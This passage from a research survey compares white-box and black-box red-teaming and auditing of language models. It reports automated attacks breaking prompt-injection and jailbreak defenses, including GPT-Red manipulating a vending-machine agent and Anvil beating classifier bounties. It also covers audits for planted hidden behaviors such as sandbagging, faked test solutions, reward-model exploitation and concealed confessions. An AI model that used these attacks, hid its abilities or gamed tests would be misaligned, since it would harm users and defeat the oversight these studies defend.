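Until someone makes that second run, the choices of skilled attackers offer indirect evidence, because an attacker free to use any method against a particular defense will pick whatever seems most likely to work. With the same freedom, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked twelve defenses in October 2025. Attack success rates against most of these defenses were originally reported as near zero.

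### Twelve defenses, attacked one at a time

Many developers of such defenses had tested them with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general method such as GCG run on little computing power. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who adapts to the defense and has plenty of computing power. All their automated attacks follow the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring them, and using the best to propose better ones.

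The researchers prepared one attack from each of four families. The gradient attack estimates useful changes in the model's continuous representation of the prompt, then converts them back into tokens. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model generates inputs, receives their scores, and has its weights updated. The search attack is a genetic algorithm in which a language model writes the mutations. For the fourth family, the researchers held an online contest with over 500 human participants.

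Some of the defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks. Most are meant to stop prompt injections hidden in emails, web pages or files.

| Defense | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
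| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to withstand attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to withstand attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to withstand attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags attacks | Search, with detector scores | Over 90% each |
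| PIGuard | A separate detector flags attacks | Search, with detector scores | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% knowing the defense |

A fixed set of attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the first two defenses. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so lenient grading can't explain the difference.

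RPO is the only defense on which they compare a gradient attack directly with another automated method. Even over all 400 of HarmBench's text behaviors, the gap between 98% and 96% would amount to eight requests. Both rates are too close to the maximum for the test to rank the two methods, but it does show that a well-tuned gradient attack can be good enough to break a defense.

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to predict. Their judgment deserves some weight, since Nicholas Carlini, who ran the gradient experiments, also helped break the image defenses of 2018 by repairing their gradients. But the published results don't test this judgment. For each defense, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work, usually search or reinforcement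 learning, so we don't know how gradient attacks would have done against the other eleven defenses. *Claudini*'s gradient methods later broke MetaSecAlign too, but they only had to make it print a word, while the search attack had to make it misuse its tools.

### What the attacker knew

Some of these attacks used more than the target's text. Against the four detectors, the search received the detector's verdict and its confidence score. Unlike the verdict alone, the score shows how close a blocked prompt came to passing, so the search can keep small improvements. This is grey-box access to the detector, even though the attacker had no access to the internals of the model behind it. Nasr and colleagues do not report how well the search would have performed without the scores.

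Attacks on MELON show more clearly how much extra information can help an attacker. This defense runs the model normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same actions both times, they probably came from instructions hidden in the data, and MELON raises an alarm. A search that used no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time because some of its inputs happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers described the defense to the language model writing the inputs, it began trying to produce inputs that worked only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

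That 19-point gain came from documentation, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box access, and required no access to the model's weights. GCG could not have used the documentation unless a person had first turned it into a new loss function, whereas a language-model attacker can read a description of the defense and change its plan. Testers who compare levels of access should therefore also consider which attack methods can use the information each level provides.

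On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, even though they had limited information and feedback. The contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone.

"Collectively" here means that a scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.3% of the time. The result supports inviting many people to attack a system, but it doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the program.

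### Why a better model makes a better attacker

Gradient attacks improve when someone redesigns the algorithm. Language-model attackers can also improve without a redesign, when a more capable model replaces the old one. The attacker has to interpret replies, guess why an attempt failed and write something more convincing, and developers keep making models better at these tasks.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks that imitate a human red-teamer. The models varied in family, size and general ability. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. From these results, the researchers derived a scaling law that predicts the success rate against a given target from the capability gap between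 attacker and target. Attackers' success also correlated with high scores on the social-science questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

A black-box success rate therefore depends on both the attacking model and the target. When HarmBench used Mixtral to attack GPT-4, the attacker was much weaker than its target, so a low score was to be expected. A better attacker would have achieved more with the same text-only access. An outside tester who can afford only a small open model may see success rates fall each year as the targets improve and the attacker doesn't.

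Training can partly make up for a lack of general ability, however. In *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce used reinforcement learning to train small open models as attackers. On 48 high-risk tasks, these attackers succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-5's main model, 90% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92% against Claude Sonnet 4. All three targets were far more capable than their attackers. The scaling law was fitted to models without this kind of training, so it may not hold for models trained to attack.

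### GPT-Red

OpenAI has worked on trained attackers for several years. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied them to jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a system that attacks OpenAI's browser agent. OpenAI trained its newest attacker, introduced in *GPT‑Red* (2026), with as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs.

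GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the target's response and tries again. In each training scenario it controls one thing that a real attacker might control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure. A varied group of defender models trains alongside it, earning rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

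The attacker works through text, but the training requires much more access because someone has to update the defenders' weights, which a customer with a chat window can't do. An outside group could copy GPT-Red's way of attacking and train against open models, but it could not run this contest with OpenAI's own models as the defenders.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, using scenarios and goals that differed from those in its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people outperformed automated search. The two results come from different contests, and OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each side made, so we can't attribute the reversal entirely to better attackers. Still, a 71-point gap is hard to explain by the number of attempts alone.

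GPT-Red also tried to make a coding agent leak private data in ten scenarios. It succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when simply instructed to attack, and it used fewer tokens. Here the specialized training added to what a capable general model could do. OpenAI reports no comparison with GCG or any other gradient attack.

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about once in 2,000 attempts. As R2D2 showed, though, a model trained to resist one attack can remain vulnerable to others. GPT-Red's attacks are far more varied than GCG's suffixes, and OpenAI measured the rate in scenarios it had kept out of training, but GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing. OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections is more informative about resistance to other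 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on it one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

### Anvil

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had outperformed people paid to find jailbreaks. Between April and September, the company had offered bounties to anyone who could get past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system attempted the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers. In 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, it found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission, and in the other it tied. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

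The following month, Anthropic announced Anvil, a system with the same results. According to an account by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anvil runs many independent copies of Claude in parallel. Researchers can suggest strategies at the start, and each copy then revises its requests based on the target's replies. Anvil depends on Claude's general reasoning and ability to work as an agent, whereas GPT-Red depends on specialized training. Anvil usually succeeds more often when built on a stronger Claude, as Panfilov and colleagues' results would suggest.

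Anvil seems to have access to more than text. Anthropic's best earlier system could return to a previous point in a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. With similar budgets, the earlier system completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and Anvil completed 118. If the scores account for much of this improvement, that suggests grey-box access to the filter is valuable. But the tools for exploring strategies were also new, so the scores may account for little of it.

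Claude sorted samples of the human and automated attacks on the biology classifiers into 54 strategies, a breakdown that a success rate would not give.

| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| People only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

Anvil had a higher average score than people on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Those 18 were more than a third of the strategies people used, so a developer who replaced the bounty program with Anvil would find more severe jailbreaks faster but might never see some of the others. Nobody has published a similar breakdown comparing a gradient attack with a language-model attacker on the same deployed system, though it would be the natural way to test whether white-box methods find different failures.

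In cybersecurity tests, Anvil's advantage over people depended partly on the rules. Outside experts reported success on 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried. Anthropic found that in nine of these successes, the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code, which broke its rule that the protected model must do all the work. Anvil succeeded under that rule in all 24 combinations, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. A real attacker would ignore the rule and use any help available.

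Anthropic also used Anvil to test whether new classifiers were better at stopping Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. That early success could have been luck, but by the time Anvil had made as many requests as the experts, it had succeeded on at least half of the 76 tasks. Its worst leaks were about as serious as the experts' worst.

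The classifier tests show why Nasr and colleagues distrust fixed attacks. When Anthropic replayed old attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4% as the classifiers improved. The protection looked more modest when Anvil could adapt. Half of its sessions still produced a substantial leak from Opus 5.5, though reaching that point took about three times as many requests with the new classifiers (9,003 instead of 2,631).

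Some simple black-box methods fail against protected systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that an automated attack worked against deployed classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, while random search failed even against basic classifiers.

### Why developers with the weights attack through text

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the weights of their own models, yet both have built their most prominent automated red-teamers around a language model that writes prompts. OpenAI used a great deal of computation on a text-based attacker that it could have used on gradients. These choices are decent evidence that the people with the most access currently find text-based attacks more productive for testing deployed systems, since at least one of the companies would probably have favored gradients if they were clearly better for this work.

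The companies' preference for text attacks is weaker evidence about what gradients could find, because they have other reasons for it. They want to know what customers and criminals, who don't have the weights, could do through the product. The product also contains more than one model. A request to Claude may pass through a classifier, then the model, then another classifier, and an agent may call a search engine or run a program along the way. Gradients can't be computed through a web search, but an attacker that reads the system's output can treat the entire system as one target.

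OpenAI wanted attacks that would teach its next model to resist prompt injection, and real injections are usually readable. Training on gibberish might teach a model to reject gibberish, as it seems to have done with R2D2. A gradient method could therefore find more failures in the same time and still be less useful for this training.

Developers do use model internals for defense. Anthropic describes a newer version of its classifiers in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The entire system adds only about 1% to the compute required. Activations can therefore be very useful to a defender even if gradients are of little use to an attacker, because recognizing an attack is a different task from composing one.

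The text-based attackers also depend on another kind of privileged access, the use of a model without its usual safeguards, which comparisons of white-box and black-box methods tend to overlook. Anvil uses copies of Claude as attackers, and Claude normally refuses to help with attacks. 智东西 reports that when Anthropic left the safeguards on for these copies, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions, most of them at the first request. An outside auditor who tried to build the same system with an ordinary account would make almost no progress. Permission to use an unrestricted attacker might help this auditor more than access to the target's weights, and the developer could grant it without revealing any weights.

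### Attacks found on a stand-in

Someone who has neither the weights nor an unrestricted attacker can still try a transfer attack, developed on an open model and aimed at a closed one. If the search succeeds for a share $s$ of requests on the open model, and a share $q$ of those successful inputs also works on the target, the success rate on the target is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{target}}=s\,q$$

Better white-box methods have raised $s$ to 100% on several small open models. For those models, further improvements in the search help only if they also raise $q$, and past results on $q are poor. GCG's suffixes barely helped against GPT-4 in HarmBench, and *TAO-Attack*'s seldom worked on GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini, though those targets are now old. In a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, who helped develop GCG and now runs the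 red-teaming company Gray Swan AI, discusses jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open models to frontier systems. He may be referring to the original GCG work, and he gives no current value for $q$.

Readable prompts seem to transfer between models better than suffixes do, as TAP's did in HarmBench. This is probably because a suffix exploits details of one model's weights, while a persuasive story exploits something that models learn from similar text and training.

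Practicing on a closer stand-in for the target should also help an attacker. OpenAI tested this with a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practiced on a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one, where it could see which tools the agent called. OpenAI then let it attack the real machine, and it achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut an expensive item to the minimum price of 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

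One machine is a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't report how often attacks that worked in the simulation failed on the real agent. But the attack needed no gradients on either side. The tester needed a faithful copy to practice on, which a company can give an outside auditor without handing over the weights.

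## Finding planted behaviors with and without internal tools

In the tests described so far, the testers knew what they wanted the model to do wrong. An auditor searching for hidden habits or goals doesn't know in advance what they are, and may not recognize a failure when it appears. For example, if a model slightly favors Russia's interests whenever it discusses policy, each answer can look reasonable by itself.

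An auditor's skill is hard to measure on an ordinary model. When an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behavior or the auditor may have missed it, and nobody can tell which. Researchers therefore plant a known behavior by training it into a copy of a model, keep it secret from the auditor, and record how often the auditor identifies it. This also lets them give the same auditor different tools and see which ones help.

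### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some are easy to notice, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain situations. One model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. Another, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that merely outputs the expected test results and presents it as a complete solution.

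The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 shows the behavior. The researchers then told Llama in its system prompt that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted their behavior when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore had an automated red-teamer extract confessions and another model rewrite the replies to remove them. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained others with KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The KTO models confessed less often. The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways and concealed each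 version in two ways, which gave 56 models.

The auditor was an investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target over several turns and set its system prompt, and it usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and a judge model checked whether any of them described the planted behavior. With 16 runs for each model and tool, the success rate is

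$$\text{success}=\frac{1}{56\times 16}\sum_{m=1}^{56}\sum_{r=1}^{16}\max_{1\le k\le 10} c(g_{m,r,k},\,b_m)$$

where $b_m$ is the behavior planted in model $m$, $g_{m,r,k}$ is the agent's $k$-th guess in run $r$, and $c$ is 1 if the judge accepts the guess and 0 otherwise. Wrong guesses cost nothing. The rate therefore shows how often the right answer was on the agent's list, and a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten guesses was true.

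Sheshadri and colleagues tested four kinds of white-box tool:

- The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens the model would favor if the calculation stopped there.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many features, each with a short description of what it seems to represent.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
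- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes, and the agent compares the result with the normal answer. One vector was meant to make the model more honest, and another imitated the effect of prefilling a confession.

Three other tools, prefilling, user-turn sampling and text completion, change the text that the model has to continue and don't use its internals. User-turn sampling makes the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned to hide only in its own replies. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format. Each of the three had a plain version and a version in which an auxiliary model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results to the agent. The agent could also read summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that had already tested each model in long conversations.

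| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without an auxiliary model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

### What the ranking does and doesn't compare

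The three best tools require grey-box access, although Sheshadri and colleagues call them black-box because they involve only text. One uses prefilling, and the other two require control over the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Many chat services allow neither. An auditor who can only type messages is limited to chat, at 35.5%, or a tool like Petri. AuditBench therefore shows that certain grey-box tools beat the white-box ones, and anyone with the weights can use both.

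The three tools did not improve on chat alone when the agent had to write the inputs itself. When an auxiliary model wrote them, the tools raised success by about 20 points on average, even though the access was the same. An agent with a suspicion could also pass it to the auxiliary model as a hint and get 100 new inputs built around it. It could not follow up this way with the white-box tools, because the logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle returned readings only from 50 fixed prompts. Some of the difference between the tools may therefore come from the agent's ability to follow up on a suspicion.

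The results also depended on how the researchers trained the target. Models with document training and SFT concealment were the easiest to audit. On these, chat alone succeeded 40.2% of the time, and the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat, so the other four averaged about 51%. On transcript-trained models with SFT concealment, white-box tools made almost no difference. On the KTO models, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points after document training and 3.8 points after transcript training.

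Text completion had the same weakness. It succeeded on 86.6% of runs on the easiest models and 82.6% on document-trained models with KTO, but it helped much less on transcript-trained ones. A model trained on documents will probably write similar ones when given raw text to continue, so the tool may have ranked first because the researchers used documents to plant half of the behaviors. On the hardest models, with transcript training and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none did more than 2.1 points better, so neither kind of access helped much. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of model is most like one that has developed a hidden behavior on its own.

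### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They compared the agent's results with simpler tests of what each tool's output contained, then read the transcripts to see what went wrong.

When a tool helped, the agent used its output to decide what to ask. One of the easier models expressed skepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy and identified the behavior in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with text completion and prefilling with an auxiliary model.

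No white-box tool helped with the target that praised Anthropic's researchers, but user-turn sampling did. When the target was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated people from different companies. With user-turn sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both with SFT concealment.

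In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied words that the target model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent about a third as many test prompts of their own as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their prompts to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They more often found the model that defers to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries), but less often found the model that withholds information to protect animals (37 runs, compared with 60). Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating those faults.

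The agent also failed to guess the right behavior from the evidence. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about code and puzzles. It made the same kind of mistake with text when Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent took this for flattery.

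A low score for a white-box tool in AuditBench partly reflects how well Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent, uses the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools, and so could get more from both the white-box tools and the plain versions of the other tools.

### Teams of human auditors

Human auditors had faced a similar test a year earlier. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the behavior, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

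The unsuccessful team lacked both white-box access and the training data, and the missing data may have mattered more, though the team's failure is often taken as evidence for white-box access. The data contained documents describing the reward models' errors, so a team could learn about the errors by reading it. Casper and colleagues would class such documents as outside-the-box access. Only one team was in this position, so its failure may also have been bad luck.

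Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, and it could lead developers to release a dangerous model without proper safeguards. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much weaker model on some tasks unless the input contained a password. The other three were honest, but two had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging, and unlike AuditBench's agent, it lost if it accused an honest one.

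In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and look for deception with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
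| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The estimates are the probabilities the team gave for sandbagging. After phase one, the team was right only about Oak, and its report recommended deploying only Cedar. Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a model that really was weaker. Changing the prompt failed because honest models also improved, sometimes by more than Cedar did. The text-based methods had done fairly well in an easier trial game, in which the sandbaggers learned from a model instructed to perform badly and the honest models had no distracting habits.

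Sheshadri and colleagues cite this game as a case where black-box access was not enough, but the blue team could also probe the model's activations. Its probes gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores on many tasks. The team didn't trust the scores, partly because double negatives also raised them, which is why the red team had chosen the double-negative habit. The tool-to-agent gap evidently affects people too, because the team had correct evidence from the activations and did not act on it.

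The team was willing to rely on evidence from fine-tuning. For each task, it trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. This restored Cedar's full performance. It would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time before trying it there. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on one science test, so the team continued to suspect it. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct example was thus better at removing sandbagging than at proving that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may also work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons than on one trained to sandbag unless given a password.

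### Extracting a known kind of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of tool on a narrower problem, in which the auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. They trained one group of models to give hints about a word without ever saying it. They trained a second group to follow instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, without revealing them. Each model in the third group treated the user as a woman or as a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. The auditor, a small language model, saw one exchange with the target and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret.

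One reason to expect internals to help is that a model must represent its secret somewhere to act on it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) showed this for the hidden word "smile". The model never wrote the word, but in the logit lens the word's probability rose sharply in some later layers.

On ordinary questions, both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditor in most cases. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, however, prefilling and user-turn sampling revealed the encoded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. No method helped much with the hidden word, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

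Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. A white-box auditor should therefore read the activations while the model performs a task that requires the secret. To choose such a task, the auditor needs some idea of what the secret is.

In an earlier draft of the study, white-box tools were much more effective than black-box tools at finding the hidden word. The models in that draft were trained only on data related to their secrets. When Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training of the word and gender models, the white-box advantage on the word disappeared, so the advantage had come from how they planted the secret.

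### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the latest training can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models with planted behaviors. They ran both versions of each model on the beginnings of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

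$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{after}}_j(x)-h^{\text{before}}_j(x)\big)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the model's activation at token $j$ of text $x$, taken from a middle layer. The researchers translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into tokens and also added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. The results often related to the planted behavior, even though the texts did not. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and adding $\bar{\delta}_j$ led the model to answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

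GPT-5, acting as the auditor, identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models when it had the activation differences and five prompts to each version of the model. With the differences but no prompts, it identified the subject for 82%. Without the differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. This is the largest advantage for white-box access in any of these studies.

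The advantage seems to come from overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its training loss by representing baking regardless of the input. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, the auditor could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the training documents. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. AuditBench's results fit this pattern. White-box tools helped on models trained only on documents about their behavior, but not on models trained on transcripts, where half of the conversations were ordinary.

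*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between two models' answers to 1,000 real users' prompts. In one, a language model described the differences in each pair of answers, and a program grouped the descriptions. The other passed the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were more active on one model's answers. The two methods were about equally accurate. Neither had access to the activations of the models under test, so the comparison doesn't show how useful those activations are.

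Kempf and colleagues did find a limit to text comparison. One of their targets, a model of the kind built by Cywiński and colleagues, assumes that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, though both picked up shorter and poorer answers, which were side effects of the training. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and none of the answers revealed it. Knowing what to ask mattered more on this model than the choice of tool, since prefilling had exposed the assumption over 90% of the time for an auditor who knew that it concerned gender and had only two answers to choose between.

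*Diff Mining* (2026) falls between white-box and black-box methods. It runs both versions of a model on the same texts, lists the tokens whose probability has risen most often, and gives the list to an agent. This requires only token probabilities, so a company could allow the comparison without revealing activations or weights.

### Newer white-box tools

AuditBench's white-box tools are no longer the best available. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single add-on on about 600 copies of one model, each with a different known behavior, so that any copy would describe its own behavior. An auditor can attach the add-on to another model derived from the same original and ask how that model behaves. With this tool, AuditBench's investigator agent succeeded 59% of the time. The best other tool in that comparison reached 53%, and the best other white-box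 tool reached 44%.

The adapter's lead over text-based tools is uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues later discovered that about a ninth of the KTO training examples had mistakenly taught models to write the user's messages. They retrained those models and repeated every experiment, and the current figure for text completion is 58.0%. Nobody has reported a result for the adapter on the corrected models. The adapter still seems to have brought white-box tools from far behind text-based tools to about level with them, though the auditor has to prepare hundreds of models before using it.

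Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on problems that human teams had worked on. On a copy of the model built by Marks and colleagues, it revealed 16 of 52 planted habits, while questioning the model without the adapter revealed two. Its reports never identified the underlying goal of scoring well with reward models. On the two sandbagging models from the game run by Taylor and colleagues, 33.0% of its reports mentioned sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that did not sandbag. A report of sandbagging is therefore a useful warning sign but far from proof that a model is sandbagging.

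Developers also use natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in one audit, the descriptions characterized a model's cleanup after an exploit as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor who saw only the model's actions would have had to guess its motive.

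However, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions sometimes make false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not reduce how often they do so. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* adds training on factual accuracy to address this.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites earlier work which found that half of the oracles' free-form answers were too vague to check. An oracle may also reconstruct the text near an activation instead of reading the model's internal state, so the auditor learns little that isn't in the transcript. The paper's methods rank answers by confidence without examples of the hidden behavior. A correct answer outranks an incorrect one about two-thirds of the time, which helps an auditor decide what to check first.

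### Do planted behaviors favor one side?

Narrow training can leave a trace that makes white-box tools seem more effective than they are, as the work on activation differences showed. To measure how much the training method matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often, but the success of four white-box tools still varied widely with the method. Quirks were often harder for the tools to identify when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real quirk might arise. They were usually much harder to identify in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

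This does not show that text-based tools would have done better, because Szablewski and colleagues deliberately used models whose ordinary answers revealed almost nothing to a reader. They checked for this and excluded a group of models that failed.

Planting a behavior can also make a model harder to audit through text alone. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to make a yes-or-no decision by a hidden rule. The training had damaged some of them so badly that they answered with a single word even when asked to explain themselves. An auditor with only chat access learns nothing from such a model, but a real product is unlikely to behave this way. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that recovered the most general ability. More realistic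 models are therefore not always harder to interpret with internal tools.

Training models not to confess should also favor white-box tools. AuditBench's developers trained their models to withstand questions and prefilled openings, but not to hide anything from a sparse autoencoder or an oracle. Taylor and colleagues forbade their red team from training against white-box detectors. Surprisingly, white-box tools still did worse than plain chat on the KTO models. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned several of the tools on 12 models that had all been trained with SFT to conceal their behaviors, so the settings may have been poorly suited to the KTO models.

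Some planted behaviors may be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen models that accompany AuditBench. Only seven showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it and clearly more often than the original model. The study's fine-tuning method worked on all seven. AuditBench's main results come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behavior more often than the original Llama did.

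Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a medical model, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 versions of it. White-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. When the agent had only text, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The need for white-box tools may therefore depend on whether a model writes down its reasons, which varies by behavior.

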